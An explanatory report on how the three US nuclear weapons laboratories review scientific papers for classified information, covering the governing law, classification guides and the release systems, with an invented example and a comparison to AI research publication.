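# Classification Review of Scientific Papers at US Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

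## The laboratories and the law of nuclear secrecy

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Staff at all three also do a great deal of open science and publish it in ordinary journals. Before a paper on a sensitive subject leaves the laboratory, a trained reviewer has to check it for classified information, which the US government legally protects from disclosure. The practice dates from the 1940s and is one of the oldest cases of hazard-based publication review, which means checking research before release for the harm its contents could enable, rather than its quality or commercial value. AI companies that hold back research because it may be dangerous now face a similar task, and the laboratories are an obvious place to look for a precedent.

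The practical problem is recruitment as much as security. A physicist who joins a weapons laboratory from a university expects to go on publishing. Los Alamos accepts this, and prints on its reports a statement that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish". But the same physicist may learn or discover things that it is a crime to disclose, and open and secret work can fall within the same discipline. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, plutonium's physical and chemical properties at standard temperature and pressure are presumptively open. The properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumptively secret if their main use is in weapons design, so a materials scientist can move from open to secret research by studying the metal at high enough pressures.

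### Government rules, private employers

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and oversees them through its National Nuclear Security Administration, but private contractors run them and employ most of the people who work there. Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, took over Los Alamos in 2018. Lawrence Livermore National Security, a consortium that includes Bechtel and the University of California, took over Livermore in 2007. National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, which Honeywell set up for the purpose, took over Sandia in 2017.

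The contract requires the employer to apply secrecy rules that the government writes. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes how this worked in 2018. DOE set out its classification programme in an internal directive, Order 475.2B. An attachment to the order, the Contractor Requirements Document, listed what a contractor had to do, and the contract made that list binding. Los Alamos then turned the list into its own laboratory policy, which staff follow like any other policy of their employer.

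Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the regulation on nuclear classification, applies directly to anyone who has access to secret nuclear information or generates information that might turn out to be secret. It also obliges agencies to write its requirements into the relevant contracts, so a Livermore physicist is bound by both federal regulation and the terms of the job. The penalties for knowing, wilful or negligent misclassification accordingly range from a reprimand, suspension or dismissal to civil or criminal penalties. On its face, that wording covers reviewers who mark too much as well as those who mark too little.

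The contractor cannot classify new information. As Sinkula explains, every authorised classifier at Los Alamos and at DOE's other contractors is a derivative classifier, a trained employee who decides whether a document contains something that a classification guide already classifies. A classification guide is a government document that lists topics and gives the classification status of each. A Classification Officer at each laboratory runs the programme and appoints, trains and tests the derivative classifiers. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023) describes a central office of specialist analysts and a large contingent of derivative classifiers spread through the technical divisions. Reviewers are thus often colleagues of the people whose papers they review, and they need to be because the regulation requires them to have expertise in the subject.

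### Two legal sources of secrecy

American nuclear secrecy rests on a statute and a presidential order, and they work in different ways.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Data falls under the definition because of its subject, regardless of who produced it or whether anyone has reviewed it.

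The presidential order covers the rest of the government's secrets, from diplomacy to conventional arms. Such information becomes National Security Information only when an official with classification authority decides to classify it. Sinkula notes that nearly every part of the executive branch has officials with this authority, whereas DOE alone controls Restricted Data. A guide for National Security Information must state how long the information stays classified, and documents can be declassified automatically when that period ends. Part 1045 forbids automatic declassification of anything that contains Restricted Data.

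Two smaller categories fall between these. Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly removed it from the Restricted Data category because it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and because they judge that the protections for National Security Information are adequate. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information is the equivalent category for information about other countries' nuclear programmes that intelligence agencies need to handle.

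| Category | Legal source | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | DOE | The detailed design of a nuclear weapon, even a retired one |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | DOE and the Department of Defense | Where the military has deployed a particular weapon |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Atomic Energy Act | DOE and the Director of National Intelligence | Details of another country's uranium enrichment |
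| National Security Information | Executive order | An authorised official in almost any agency | Plans for defence against a terrorist attack |

Every category has the same three levels, based on how much damage disclosure could do. For Restricted Data, Top Secret means that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret means serious damage. Confidential, the lowest level, means "undue risk to the common defense and security". At each level, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm. A full marking, such as "Secret Restricted Data", combines the level with the category, which is independent of the level and gives the legal basis for secrecy.

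Both legal sources were still in place in the second half of 2026. The present text of Part 1045 comes from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a rule that the department amended in June and November 2023. In May 2026 the department issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which would have attached expiry dates to 28 parts of its regulations in response to a presidential order on energy rules. Part 1045 would have lapsed after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department expected no serious opposition but received some. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, but left an identical proposal pending with no date for a decision.

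A lapse would have removed the published limits on how DOE uses the Restricted Data category, including a ban on classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. It would not have declassified any information, because the Atomic Energy Act itself establishes the category.

The presidential order in force is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treats it as the governing order, and the eCFR text of 6 August 2026 still cites it. A president can replace such an order by signing a new one, but changing the definition of Restricted Data requires an act of Congress.

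### Born secret

Because the Act classifies information by subject, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. This doctrine is known as "born secret." If a Los Alamos physicist works out an improvement to a weapon on a whiteboard, the work is classified before any reviewer has seen it.

Part 1045 sets out a procedure for applying the doctrine and also softens it. New information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an initial determination. To classify the information, the Director must find that it fits the definition and also that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. In deciding this, the Director must weigh seven criteria. Four concern harm: whether release would help anyone develop countermeasures to US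 weapons, help states seeking a bomb, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. Two concern benefits to public welfare (including debate, education and economic growth) and to the running of government programmes. The last is whether the information is already so widely known, or so obvious to an expert, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. The Director may not classify the information if significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy.

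The eventual decision is therefore much less strict than the strict default. DOE first issued Part 1045 in 1997, during a decade of openness reforms, and the regulation's lists of presumptions also favor openness. Basic science is presumptively unclassified, including mathematics, chemistry, and theoretical and experimental physics. So are magnetic confinement fusion, most civilian reactor technology, and the date, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests. An approximate yield such as "less than 20 kilotons" is generally unclassified, while the specific yield of a weapon is presumptively classified. These presumptions are only starting points, and a new result in an unclassified field can still turn out to be classified.

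The words "whoever produces it" are the contentious part of the doctrine, because they imply that a private citizen with no clearance and no government money can create a state secret by working out an idea. The government relied on the Act in 1979 when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Part 1045 asserts a power over private work, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, in person and in writing, and DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register without giving details. This procedure seems hard to reconcile with the doctrine, since information that was secret from birth would not obviously need the Secretary's signature. The ambiguity does not help laboratory scientists, because they work under a government contract and the procedure does not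 apply to their work.

### From the Manhattan Project to 1953

The doctrine that atomic information is "born classified" is older than the law. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, uses the term for all atomic information in the wartime Manhattan Project, and finds that officials gave little thought to principles until they had to decide what to release. Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification and the bombing of Nagasaki, which revealed that plutonium could fuel a bomb, as the second. The third was the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that the government published on 11 August 1945, two days after Nagasaki.

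Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the report, drew up the rules for its contents with Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. An item had to pass three tests. It had to be important for understanding the project, or be of real use to American scientists. Competent scientists had to know it already, or be able to guess it from existing knowledge and the news that the bomb had worked. Finally, it had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that 15 competent people, at most five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

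In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a lasting policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, reported within days of its first meeting. They doubted that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. They conceded that if war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to keep much of it closed, but said that doing so would leave the country disastrously weak perhaps twenty years on. For the longer term, they trusted in "a completely free and open development of science". The committee members had an interest in publishing, but they had also just built the weapon and knew better than anyone how valuable the secrets were. President Truman approved their policy, and the first declassification guide followed on 30 March 1946.

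Disagreement over how to read the guide began almost at once. The Army kept an item secret unless the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several of the project's scientists objected that the guide was meant to give broad direction and leave the details to expert reviewers, and they won. In August 1946 a committee of senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". The project declassified about 500 documents by the end of that year.

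The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made Restricted Data a legal category and, from 1 January 1947, gave control of nuclear secrets to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE. The Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Quist calls this an exacting standard, since almost any technical fact might be of some help to an adversary. The 1954 Act replaced it with the looser test of "undue risk". Even under the stricter standard, reviewers in 1947 recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 documents they examined.

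The contractors' part in the system took shape in 1948, when the Commission allowed the directors of contractor laboratories to release reports in certain fields without first sending them to Washington, provided the directors found no Restricted Data in them. A new guide listed the fields that were unlikely to involve secrets. By July 1953 Los Alamos and Sandia each had a classification board. The Los Alamos board was also the final authority for the Commission's whole Santa Fe field office, which ran the weapons work. Its head was Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director and an employee of the University of California, which then held the contract. Government and contractor had in effect merged on the question of what was secret. Over three years the field office's board issued more than 1,500 written decisions, while the field office and its contractors were producing some 15 million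 classified documents a year. With so many documents, a board could settle how to interpret the guides, but someone closer to the work had to read the papers.

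## The written guides that say what is secret

A derivative classifier checks whether a paper contains information that is, in Sinkula's words, "in substance" the same as something a guide classifies. Officials at DOE headquarters have already weighed the harm, so the classifier applies their decision rather than judging whether the paper is dangerous.

The guides also determine which papers need review. The Department of Energy (DOE) calls a field a "classified subject area" if it has issued a guide for it. Examples in *Understanding Classification*, its brochure for headquarters staff, range from nuclear assembly systems to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. UCOR, the contractor that cleans up DOE's Oak Ridge site, reminds its staff that even unclassified information in such an area needs review. Adding text to a reviewed document creates a new document, which needs its own review.

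### Who writes the guides

Department of Energy Order 475.2B, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), contains the rules for guides and reviewers. Under the order, the Director of the Office of Classification approves and cancels every guide, with the agreement of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) when that agency is responsible for the information.

The Director rules on new Restricted Data and also makes almost all of DOE's original decisions on National Security Information, which classify something for the first time. In 2022, ten officials at DOE and the NNSA had the power to make such decisions (Department of Energy, 2022). They must be federal employees, which rules out the laboratories' contractor staff.

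A headquarters analyst writes or revises each guide with a working group of technical experts and classification staff from the affected sites. Contractor scientists therefore help write the guides, though they have no power to issue them. New analysts typically first spend up to three months reviewing documents to learn how hard the guides can be to use. A laboratory's Classification Officer may draft a more detailed local guide if it is based on existing guidance and the Director approves it. Sinkula describes Los Alamos as a major contributor to DOE's guides as well as a user of them.

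Order 475.2B dates from October 2014, and the Department of Energy (DOE) had not replaced it by August 2026. That month, DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) cancelled eight other security orders, including those on information security and on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, a restricted category below classified, but left 475.2B in place and cited it as a reference. The order's page on DOE's directives site, *DOE O 475.2B, Identifying Classified Information* (Nelson-Burns, 2014), also lists it as current. The order still cites section numbers of Part 1045 that DOE changed in 2018.

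### Topics and bulletins

A guide consists mainly of topics. Each topic describes one element of information and gives its classification, which may be "unclassified". DOE had 128 guides in 2022, and 88 of them contained 3,374 topics on National Security Information. That count excludes topics on Restricted Data.

A guide for National Security Information must state how long the secrecy lasts and precisely what needs protection, at what level and for what reason. A terse example, from a quiz in a May 2005 Department of Energy newsletter, is a topic classified "SNSI 25X2 [40]". The S means Secret, NSI means National Security Information, and the rest specifies what the classifier must write on the document about declassification. Restricted Data never expires automatically, so topics on it need no such instruction.

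DOE also stores background data on each topic, including the original decision behind it, the reasons for that decision, and links to topics in other guides that cover the same information. When the classification of a fact changes, these links help analysts find every topic they need to amend.

Writing a guide can take a long time. According to the 2005 newsletter, a working group reviewed a new guide on the plasma separation process, a method of separating isotopes, in October 2003, and DOE was still resolving technical issues nineteen months later. Between editions, DOE therefore issues classification bulletins, which are guides of limited scope that can announce a new decision, declassify something or clarify a topic. The no-comment policy, for example, is in a bulletin called GEN-16. Classifiers can rely on a bulletin at once, and DOE adds it to the relevant guide at the next revision.

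The Department of Energy's order requires a cover-to-cover review of each guide at least every five years. Once a new or revised guide reaches a laboratory, the Classification Officer has 60 days to distribute it, and recipients have 45 days to enter any page changes. A reviewer can therefore meet every deadline and still apply a superseded topic more than three months after its replacement arrived. If DOE has reclassified information or raised its level, the Classification Officer must tell recipients as soon as possible, but the order doesn't require the same speed when information is no longer classified.

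In 2005, the newsletter reported that DOE's inspections often found guides poorly distributed and maintained. By 2022, DOE was distributing guides electronically where possible, which probably helped.

### Open facts that are secret together

Facts that are unclassified on their own may be classified in combination, so a reviewer has to check a paper's facts together as well as one at a time. DOE distinguishes two ways that combining facts can make them classified.

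Classification by association occurs when a few facts, usually two, form a classified statement when combined. The Department of Energy explained in the 2005 newsletter that many guide topics cover facts that become classified when linked to a specific weapon or test. The facts may appear in the same sentence or pages apart. Spotting the link can require inside knowledge, such as the nickname of a material used in a particular weapon.

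In classification by compilation, a large collection of items, often similar, is classified because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value, even if no single item is sensitive. The newsletter's example is a series of requests under the Freedom of Information Act that ties particular documents to particular questions and answers.

Associations and compilations differ in who may decide whether they are classified. An association must rest on an existing guide topic, so a derivative classifier can decide. Compilations seldom have a topic, presumably because guide writers cannot foresee every collection. A derivative classifier may apply a topic if there is one. Otherwise, the Director decides for Restricted Data, and an official with original classification authority decides for National Security Information. For Formerly Restricted Data, a designated Department of Defense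 official may also decide, according to the January 2025 text of Part 1045 on FindLaw.

A document classified as a compilation must carry a warning against using it as the source for another classification decision. Without the warning, a later reviewer might classify a harmless line just because it came from that document.

Sinkula adds a corollary, the Keystone Principle, under which nobody may divide classified information into components that are all unclassified. Suppose it is secret that a certain weapon contains a certain metal. DOE could allow people to say either that the weapon contains "material K" or that "material K" is the metal, but not both, because any reader could combine the two statements.

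This rule can be reconciled with classification by association, in which every separate fact may be unclassified, if the link between the facts counts as a component. "The laboratory studies this metal" and "this weapon exists" do not together imply that the weapon contains the metal. An author reveals the secret only by supplying that connection, so DOE can classify the connection without classifying either fact.

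### The decision, step by step

The Los Alamos handbook reduces the classifier's work to a flow chart, which Sinkula also explains in prose. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The classifier checks that the subject is within his or her expertise and written authority. If not, the document goes to another classifier or to the laboratory's Classification Office.
2. The classifier considers whether another US agency or a foreign government might regard any of the information as classified. If so, he or she looks for a joint guide or one from that agency, with the Classification Office's help if necessary.
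3. The classifier compares DOE's own information with DOE's guides. If they do not settle the matter, the document goes to the Classification Office.
4. If the document contains classified information, the classifier decides the level and category of the whole document, its abstract and its title.
5. If it does not, the classifier considers whether it contains restricted but unclassified information, such as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information.
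6. If it contains neither, the classifier tells the author that the document is unclassified. No marking is necessary.

The third step requires most of the judgement. Sinkula tells classifiers to consider how the information is used, what a reader could infer from it in context, and whether it could form a classified association with other open information. Answering these questions requires knowledge of the science and of what is already public, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

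In the fourth step, a document takes the highest level and the highest category found anywhere in it, so its overall marking may not match any single part of it. If one paragraph is Secret National Security Information and another is Confidential Restricted Data, the whole document is marked Secret Restricted Data.

### A materials paper with the wrong introduction

In an invented example, a metallurgist at a weapons laboratory measures how much a commercial aluminium alloy expands between 20 and 200 degrees Celsius. The metallurgist writes in the paper's introduction that the alloy forms the casing of the Heron, an imaginary warhead. Three topics in the relevant guide, also imaginary, apply to the paper.

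| Invented guide topic | Classification |
|---|---|
| Thermal expansion of commercial aluminium alloys | Unclassified |
| The existence of the Heron warhead | Unclassified |
| The association of a specific alloy with the Heron's casing | Secret Restricted Data |

The reviewer is a materials scientist with authority over weapon materials, so the paper passes the first step. It also passes the second, because it contains no information from another agency. In the third step, all the measurements are unclassified under the first topic, and the warhead's name is unclassified under the second. But the sentence that gives the purpose of the work falls under the third topic, which makes the paper Secret Restricted Data even though every number in it could appear in an engineering handbook.

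The author deletes the sentence that states the alloy's purpose, and the reviewer rereads the paper as a new document. The reviewer then notices that the acknowledgements thank the "Heron casing project", which makes the same association, so the author deletes that line too. The reviewer also has to consider whether an informed reader could infer the alloy's purpose from the choice of temperatures. If not, only the first topic applies. The reviewer finds no restricted information in the fifth step and the paper is unclassified, although the laboratory still has to clear it for public release.

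Other scientists can use and check the published measurements but cannot learn why the laboratory made them. If colleagues with clearances need to know the purpose, the author can put it in a classified addendum. The text of Part 1045 on FindLaw prescribes this method where it is important to make as much information as possible public.

It is easier for an author to show a classifier an early draft than to have a finished paper redacted. The Department of Energy's *Introduction to DOE Classification* (2017) allows staff to mark an unfinished document as a working paper and protect it at the highest level it might need, for up to 180 days, before a classifier reviews it. Once a classifier has marked the finished paper Secret, removing the classified passages to make an open version counts as redaction, which requires two reviewers under Order 475.2B. The second must be a derivative declassifier,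 an official with separate authority to remove classification.

### When no topic fits

Suppose the experiment also revealed an effect that no topic covers. The reviewer cannot classify it, because a derivative classifier is not allowed to assign a level or category to information outside the guides. The reviewer also cannot assume that it is open, since Sinkula warns that the lack of a topic classifying something "does not mean that the information is unclassified". The question goes to the laboratory's Classification Officer, then to a federal counterpart at the local DOE field office and, if it concerns possible new Restricted Data, to the Director.

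While a decision is pending, the Department of Energy's order requires everyone to protect the information at the highest level and category that might apply. If two topics conflict, the stricter one governs until someone resolves the conflict. When the Department revised Part 1045 in 2018, it raised the minimum protection for possible Restricted Data awaiting a decision from Confidential to Secret, on the ground that most Restricted Data is Secret. Because the information stays protected until the Director decides, a slow decision can harm an author trying to publish as much as an unfavourable one. When the Director does decide, the rule is not to classify information if significant doubt remains.

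A classifier may declare a document unclassified without a current guide topic if the document has no technical or programmatic content, or if its information is identical to something the government has officially released as unclassified. The order also allows a classifier to rely on an "unclassified" topic from a cancelled guide when no current guide covers the point.

The remaining prohibitions keep classifiers within their competence. Classifiers may not declassify a document or lower its level, work outside their field, or check for export-controlled information, which is a separate review. Sinkula advises them to refuse even a document in their authorised field if they lack the expertise to review it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (January 2022), addressed to the manager of the Los Alamos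 Field Office, dealt with someone who had signed a document as a derivative classifier without the proper authority. The inspectors made four recommendations to prevent this from happening again.

### What written topics gain and cost

The main advantage of this design is that a decision to classify has a stated basis. A classified document must name the classifier and identify the guide or guides behind the decision. A scientist who objects can argue that the reviewer misread the topic, which the laboratory can correct, or that the topic itself is wrong, which only DOE can correct. Without guides, each of the many classifiers at a laboratory would have to judge alone how dangerous a paper is, and an author could dispute little except the reviewer's opinion.

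In the headquarters tests that the Department of Energy described in 2022, candidates had to cite the guide topic behind each answer, and a classifier with broad authority had to pass more than 30 tests covering nearly 50 guides. Sinkula acknowledges that broadly worded topics still lead to different interpretations. The Classification Office can overrule a classifier's reading, but it does not penalise a classifier who followed the proper procedures.

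It is harder to reconstruct why a classifier judged a document unclassified than why a classifier judged it classified. Unclassified documents require no marking, and Los Alamos only encouraged its classifiers to keep records of what they had reviewed.

The more serious weakness is that a discovery in a field without a guide does not automatically trigger a review, because a classified subject area is by definition one with a guide. Under some guide topics, classifiers must protect certain new developments at the highest level and refer them to headquarters, which partly fills the gap. Otherwise, the system depends on a scientist or manager noticing that a result might be Restricted Data.

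A topic can also stay in a guide after the reason for classifying it has gone. In its 2022 review, DOE asked whether the information in each National Security Information topic should stay classified, and for how long. It extended the duration of 12 of the 3,374 topics and shortened none. DOE says it revises guides continuously, which may have left little for the review to correct. But the review is weak evidence that the guides were up to date, because the person assigned to check each guide was its primary author, who had less reason than an outsider to find the topics excessive.

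Outside such reviews, the Department of Energy reported, declassification typically begins when a user of a guide challenges it. This is evidence that argument can change the topics in a guide, but most authors are not users. At Los Alamos, only derivative classifiers may possess the guides, because interpreting them takes training, and some guides are themselves classified. Other staff can see extracts from certain guides, with the reasons for classification and some broad guidance. An author may therefore have to comply with a topic, or contest it, without having read it. Los Alamos expects its classifiers to discuss the relevant guidance with colleagues in their part of the laboratory, and UCOR advises staff to consult a classifier before they begin work in a classified subject area.

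## How a paper gets from draft to release

In the invented example, the metallurgist's paper no longer connects the alloy with a warhead, and a derivative classifier has found it unclassified. Suppose the metallurgist works at Los Alamos and wants to submit the paper to a journal. The metallurgist's line manager and the laboratory's Classification Office must approve it first. Their approvals and the classifier's all go through an electronic system called RASSTI, the Review and Approval System for Scientific and Technical Information.

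### The author's submission

The process depends on the author to start it. Sinkula explains that anyone who originates a document in a potentially classified subject area, including students, managers and subcontractors' staff, has to take it to a derivative classifier.

Templeton (2021), in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*, takes staff at one Los Alamos office through the system screen by screen. The example is an article for a website, but research papers use the same system. The steps are roughly these:

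1. The author enters the authors' names, the exact title, the type of document, where it will appear and who paid for the work. The author also states whether the work might be patentable.
2. The author selects the audience. The option "LA-UR" requests unlimited public release.
3. The author states whether the paper falls within a Designated Unclassified Subject Area, a field that DOE has exempted from classification review. If it does not, it needs a full review.
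4. The author names a derivative classifier and a line manager, who must be two different people.
5. The author uploads the paper, chooses whether to release it through DOE's public archive, and gives the reviewers a deadline.
6. RASSTI sends the author a confirmation email, which the author forwards to the classifier and the manager with the paper attached.
7. The author receives an email as each reviewer finishes. The Classification Office comes last and assigns the release number.

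The author chooses the first reviewer. Staff in Templeton's office could pick any of four classifiers. An author who wanted an easy review could presumably go to the most lenient colleague, but the Classification Office would still see the paper afterwards.

Templeton does not explain what the line manager is approving. Sinkula makes managers responsible for telling their staff which parts of their work are classified, so a manager may recognise a link to a weapons programme that the classifier missed. But the instructions do not restrict managers to objecting on security grounds.

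### Why public release needs a second review

An internal document in a classified subject area needs review by only one derivative classifier. If the document is for the public, the Classification Officer or a Classification Office analyst must also review it. According to Sinkula, one classifier can approve a web page for the laboratory's internal "yellow" network, but a page for a public "green" server goes through RASSTI or straight to the Classification Office. The rule for public documents also covers material for news organisations and testimony to Congress.

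The difference probably reflects how hard each kind of mistake is to undo. If a classifier wrongly clears an internal memo, most of the readers are laboratory employees and the laboratory can try to retrieve the copies, but it cannot recall a journal article.

The second review also brings in wider knowledge, because a derivative classifier works in one field and may not know that another division uses the same alloy. *Protecting the enterprise* (Del Mauro, 2023), a Los Alamos magazine profile of Classification Officer Diana Hollis, describes a team of analysts who meet to discuss difficult cases. Each is an expert in at least one classified programme and is expected to learn about the others.

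At Oak Ridge, UCOR likewise requires a further review before public release, even for information already marked unclassified. It counts a briefing as public release if any member of the public attends.

Los Alamos has weaker controls on documents that will stay inside the laboratory. It has a second electronic system for them, the Review Only System (ROSY), which, like RASSTI, gives authors a list of authorised classifiers to choose from. However, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in a 2022 report that internal documents did not have to go through either system, which allowed an employee to review five of them without authority. The employee had seen their own name on an unofficial list and believed that a course on classifying emails had given them the authority. An authorised classifier later checked all five documents and agreed with the markings. The inspectors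 considered the risk of the same thing happening in RASSTI very low.

### Who the reviewers are

To become a derivative classifier at Los Alamos, a scientist needs a written nomination from a line manager, who specifies the subjects the nominee will cover. The nominee must have demonstrated competence in those subjects and hold a Q clearance, the DOE clearance for access to Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data. Once the nominee has completed training and passed a test on the principles of classification, the Classification Officer appoints them in writing. According to Sinkula, those who pass are almost always senior, full-time employees with a background in physical science or engineering.

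Classifiers attend refresher training every year and take another test every two years. They must also show that they use their authority reliably and still need it. The laboratory cancels the authority of anyone whose gross negligence or carelessness leads to a misclassification.

Del Mauro calls the derivative classifiers volunteers. The analysts in the Classification Office do the work full time, and for several years the office had too few of them. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, a 2017 DOE evaluation found that the office lacked the staff to train and keep track of its classifiers. The problem was still unresolved in 2019, when survey respondents repeatedly described the office as overworked.

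Hollis was about to retire that year. At the annual meeting of the laboratory's classifiers, which senior managers attended, she warned that Los Alamos was losing classification expertise faster than it could replace it. She held up a book and a magazine that the laboratory had published and said neither could appear without classification experts. The laboratory put her in charge of the office.

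In July 2021 Los Alamos moved the analysts' jobs from its professional grade to its technical one, and more experienced scientists and engineers applied. A month later, DOE judged the staffing sufficient. An undated Los Alamos job advertisement, *R&D Manager 6*, lists a salary of $192,100 to $351,800 for a manager in the office. The office now also runs the separate export-control check and handles Freedom of Information Act requests.

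### Subjects exempt from review

Much of what Los Alamos publishes has nothing to do with weapons, and reviewing all of it would use up the time of its few analysts. DOE therefore approves Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs). Sinkula describes papers in these areas as the only documents about the laboratory's activities that can reach the public without Classification Office review. These papers still have to go through RASSTI.

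Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs) Program Information and User's Guide* (1995) explains how the exemption worked when it was new. The exempt areas included earth sciences, the human genome, several branches of biology, geothermal energy and particle accelerators. An exemption applied to a subject rather than a group or programme, so any employee who understood its limits could use it. Each exemption was valid at only one laboratory, so Los Alamos staff could not use Livermore's separate list.

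Each area had its own exclusions. Earth sciences left out nuclear explosions and their effects, molecular biology left out organisms with potential uses in biological warfare, and accelerator research left out the production of tritium for weapons. Sixteen general exclusions applied to every area. One covered any information that came from a classified programme or had a classified application, "whether or not stated". It would apply to the metallurgist's paper even without the sentence about the warhead, because the alloy's use in the casing is a classified application.

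An author claimed the exemption by writing a code for the area, such as "GENOME", in place of the classifier's signature. No one reviewed the paper for classified information, but the Classification Group, as the office was then called, still gave it a release number, passed it to the laboratory's patent lawyers and sent it to DOE's archive.

This arrangement relies on the judgement of the author, who knows the work best but also most wants it published. Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to limit the risk by telling authors to use a DUSA only if there was "absolutely no question" that it applied. Authors who misused one could lose the right to use any DUSA, and could face a security infraction if the paper contained classified or sensitive information.

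Employees could also propose a new area by drafting a definition and a list of exclusions for DOE to approve. This let a scientist in an open field make the case for publication once for the whole field, rather than for every paper.

### The release number and the archive

An LA-UR number shows that Los Alamos National Laboratory has cleared a document for the public. LA-UR stands for "Los Alamos unlimited release", according to the record of the laboratory's 2017 training talk *How to Get an LA-UR*. The laboratory explains on an archived library page that most kinds of public work receive a number, including journal articles, book chapters, talks and web pages. Many of these later appear in journals or conference proceedings, and scientists cite those that don't by their LA-UR numbers.

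The paper goes last to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which collects the results of department-funded research. According to the same library page, some cleared documents have not reached OSTI because of access restrictions or missing electronic copies, and the library had to email authors for their files.

Classified reports also go to OSTI, over a separate secure network. The office accepts material up to Secret Restricted Data but nothing Top Secret, according to OSTI's *STI Program for Classified & Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI)*. Approved users can search descriptions of the reports, and the laboratory that produced a report decides who may read it. If the metallurgist wrote a classified addendum about the warhead, colleagues elsewhere with the right clearance could learn that it existed and ask for a copy.

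Los Alamos states in the disclaimer on its reports that it supports the right to publish but, as an institution, "does not endorse the viewpoint of a publication or guarantee its technical ...". This ought to make approval easier, since a manager can sign off a paper without agreeing with it. But the disclaimer gives authors no way to enforce the right to publish. The standard disclaimers in the Livermore and Sandia documents described below also distance the institution from its authors' opinions, but do not mention academic freedom.

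### Livermore and Sandia

The other two laboratories also combine a derivative classifier with a central office, but they involve different people in the remaining approvals.

| Laboratory | Example of a release number | What the number contains | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | LA-UR-21-31475 | Year and running number | Derivative classifier, line manager, Classification Office |
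| Livermore | LLNL-PRES-796969 | Type of product (here a presentation) and running number | For software: derivative classifier, the directorate that paid for the work, Innovation and Partnerships Office, Office of Classification and Export Control |
| Sandia | SAND2013-4050P | Year, running number and a letter for the type of product | Derivative classifier, classification department, line manager, and managers who check the laboratory's house style |

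Sandia National Laboratories currently requires a formal Information Release process for anything intended for Congress or for a public, widespread or unknown audience (*Initial Security Briefing*, 2025). The list of approvers in the table comes from an older training note, Sandia's *Export Control Training Scenario* (2013).

The best source on the individual steps is Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide to Preparing SAND Reports and Other Communication Products* (2007), written when Lockheed Martin ran the laboratory. Authors finished peer review first and were told to see a derivative classifier as early as possible if they had any doubts. They then uploaded the paper for the other reviewers. If the reviewers disagreed about its classification, an analyst worked with the classifier and the author until they agreed. Classified papers could not go into the electronic system, so someone had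 to carry a printed copy to each reviewer.

Sandia issued the release number once the author agreed to make the reviewers' corrections. The author could then send the corrected version to the print shop without uploading it again, so the reviewers did not necessarily see the final text.

The guide also offered a shorter route for less formal releases, which needed approval from only the author's own managers and a derivative classifier and received no SAND number. The 2025 rule appears to allow little use of this route, at least for public audiences.

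Sandia also draws the line between internal and public differently from Los Alamos. The 2007 guide treated widespread internal distribution like public release. Sandia's training slides define this category as information for an internal audience that is protected only by a network password. A report that any employee can open therefore needs the full review, which makes sense if the concern is how many people could read it.

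Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes its procedure for software in more detail than its procedure for papers. Its *FAQ* for programmers states that everything the laboratory produces must follow its review and release policy. The programmers share their code on GitHub, a commercial website, and the policy applies even to private pages there because the files sit on another company's servers. The policy also covers later additions to a program.

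Lee's poster, *Releasing Open Source Software at the Lab*, lists the four approvers in the table. At least two have interests besides secrecy. The directorate that funded the work helps decide whether to give it away, and the Innovation and Partnerships Office reviews software the laboratory might prefer to license.

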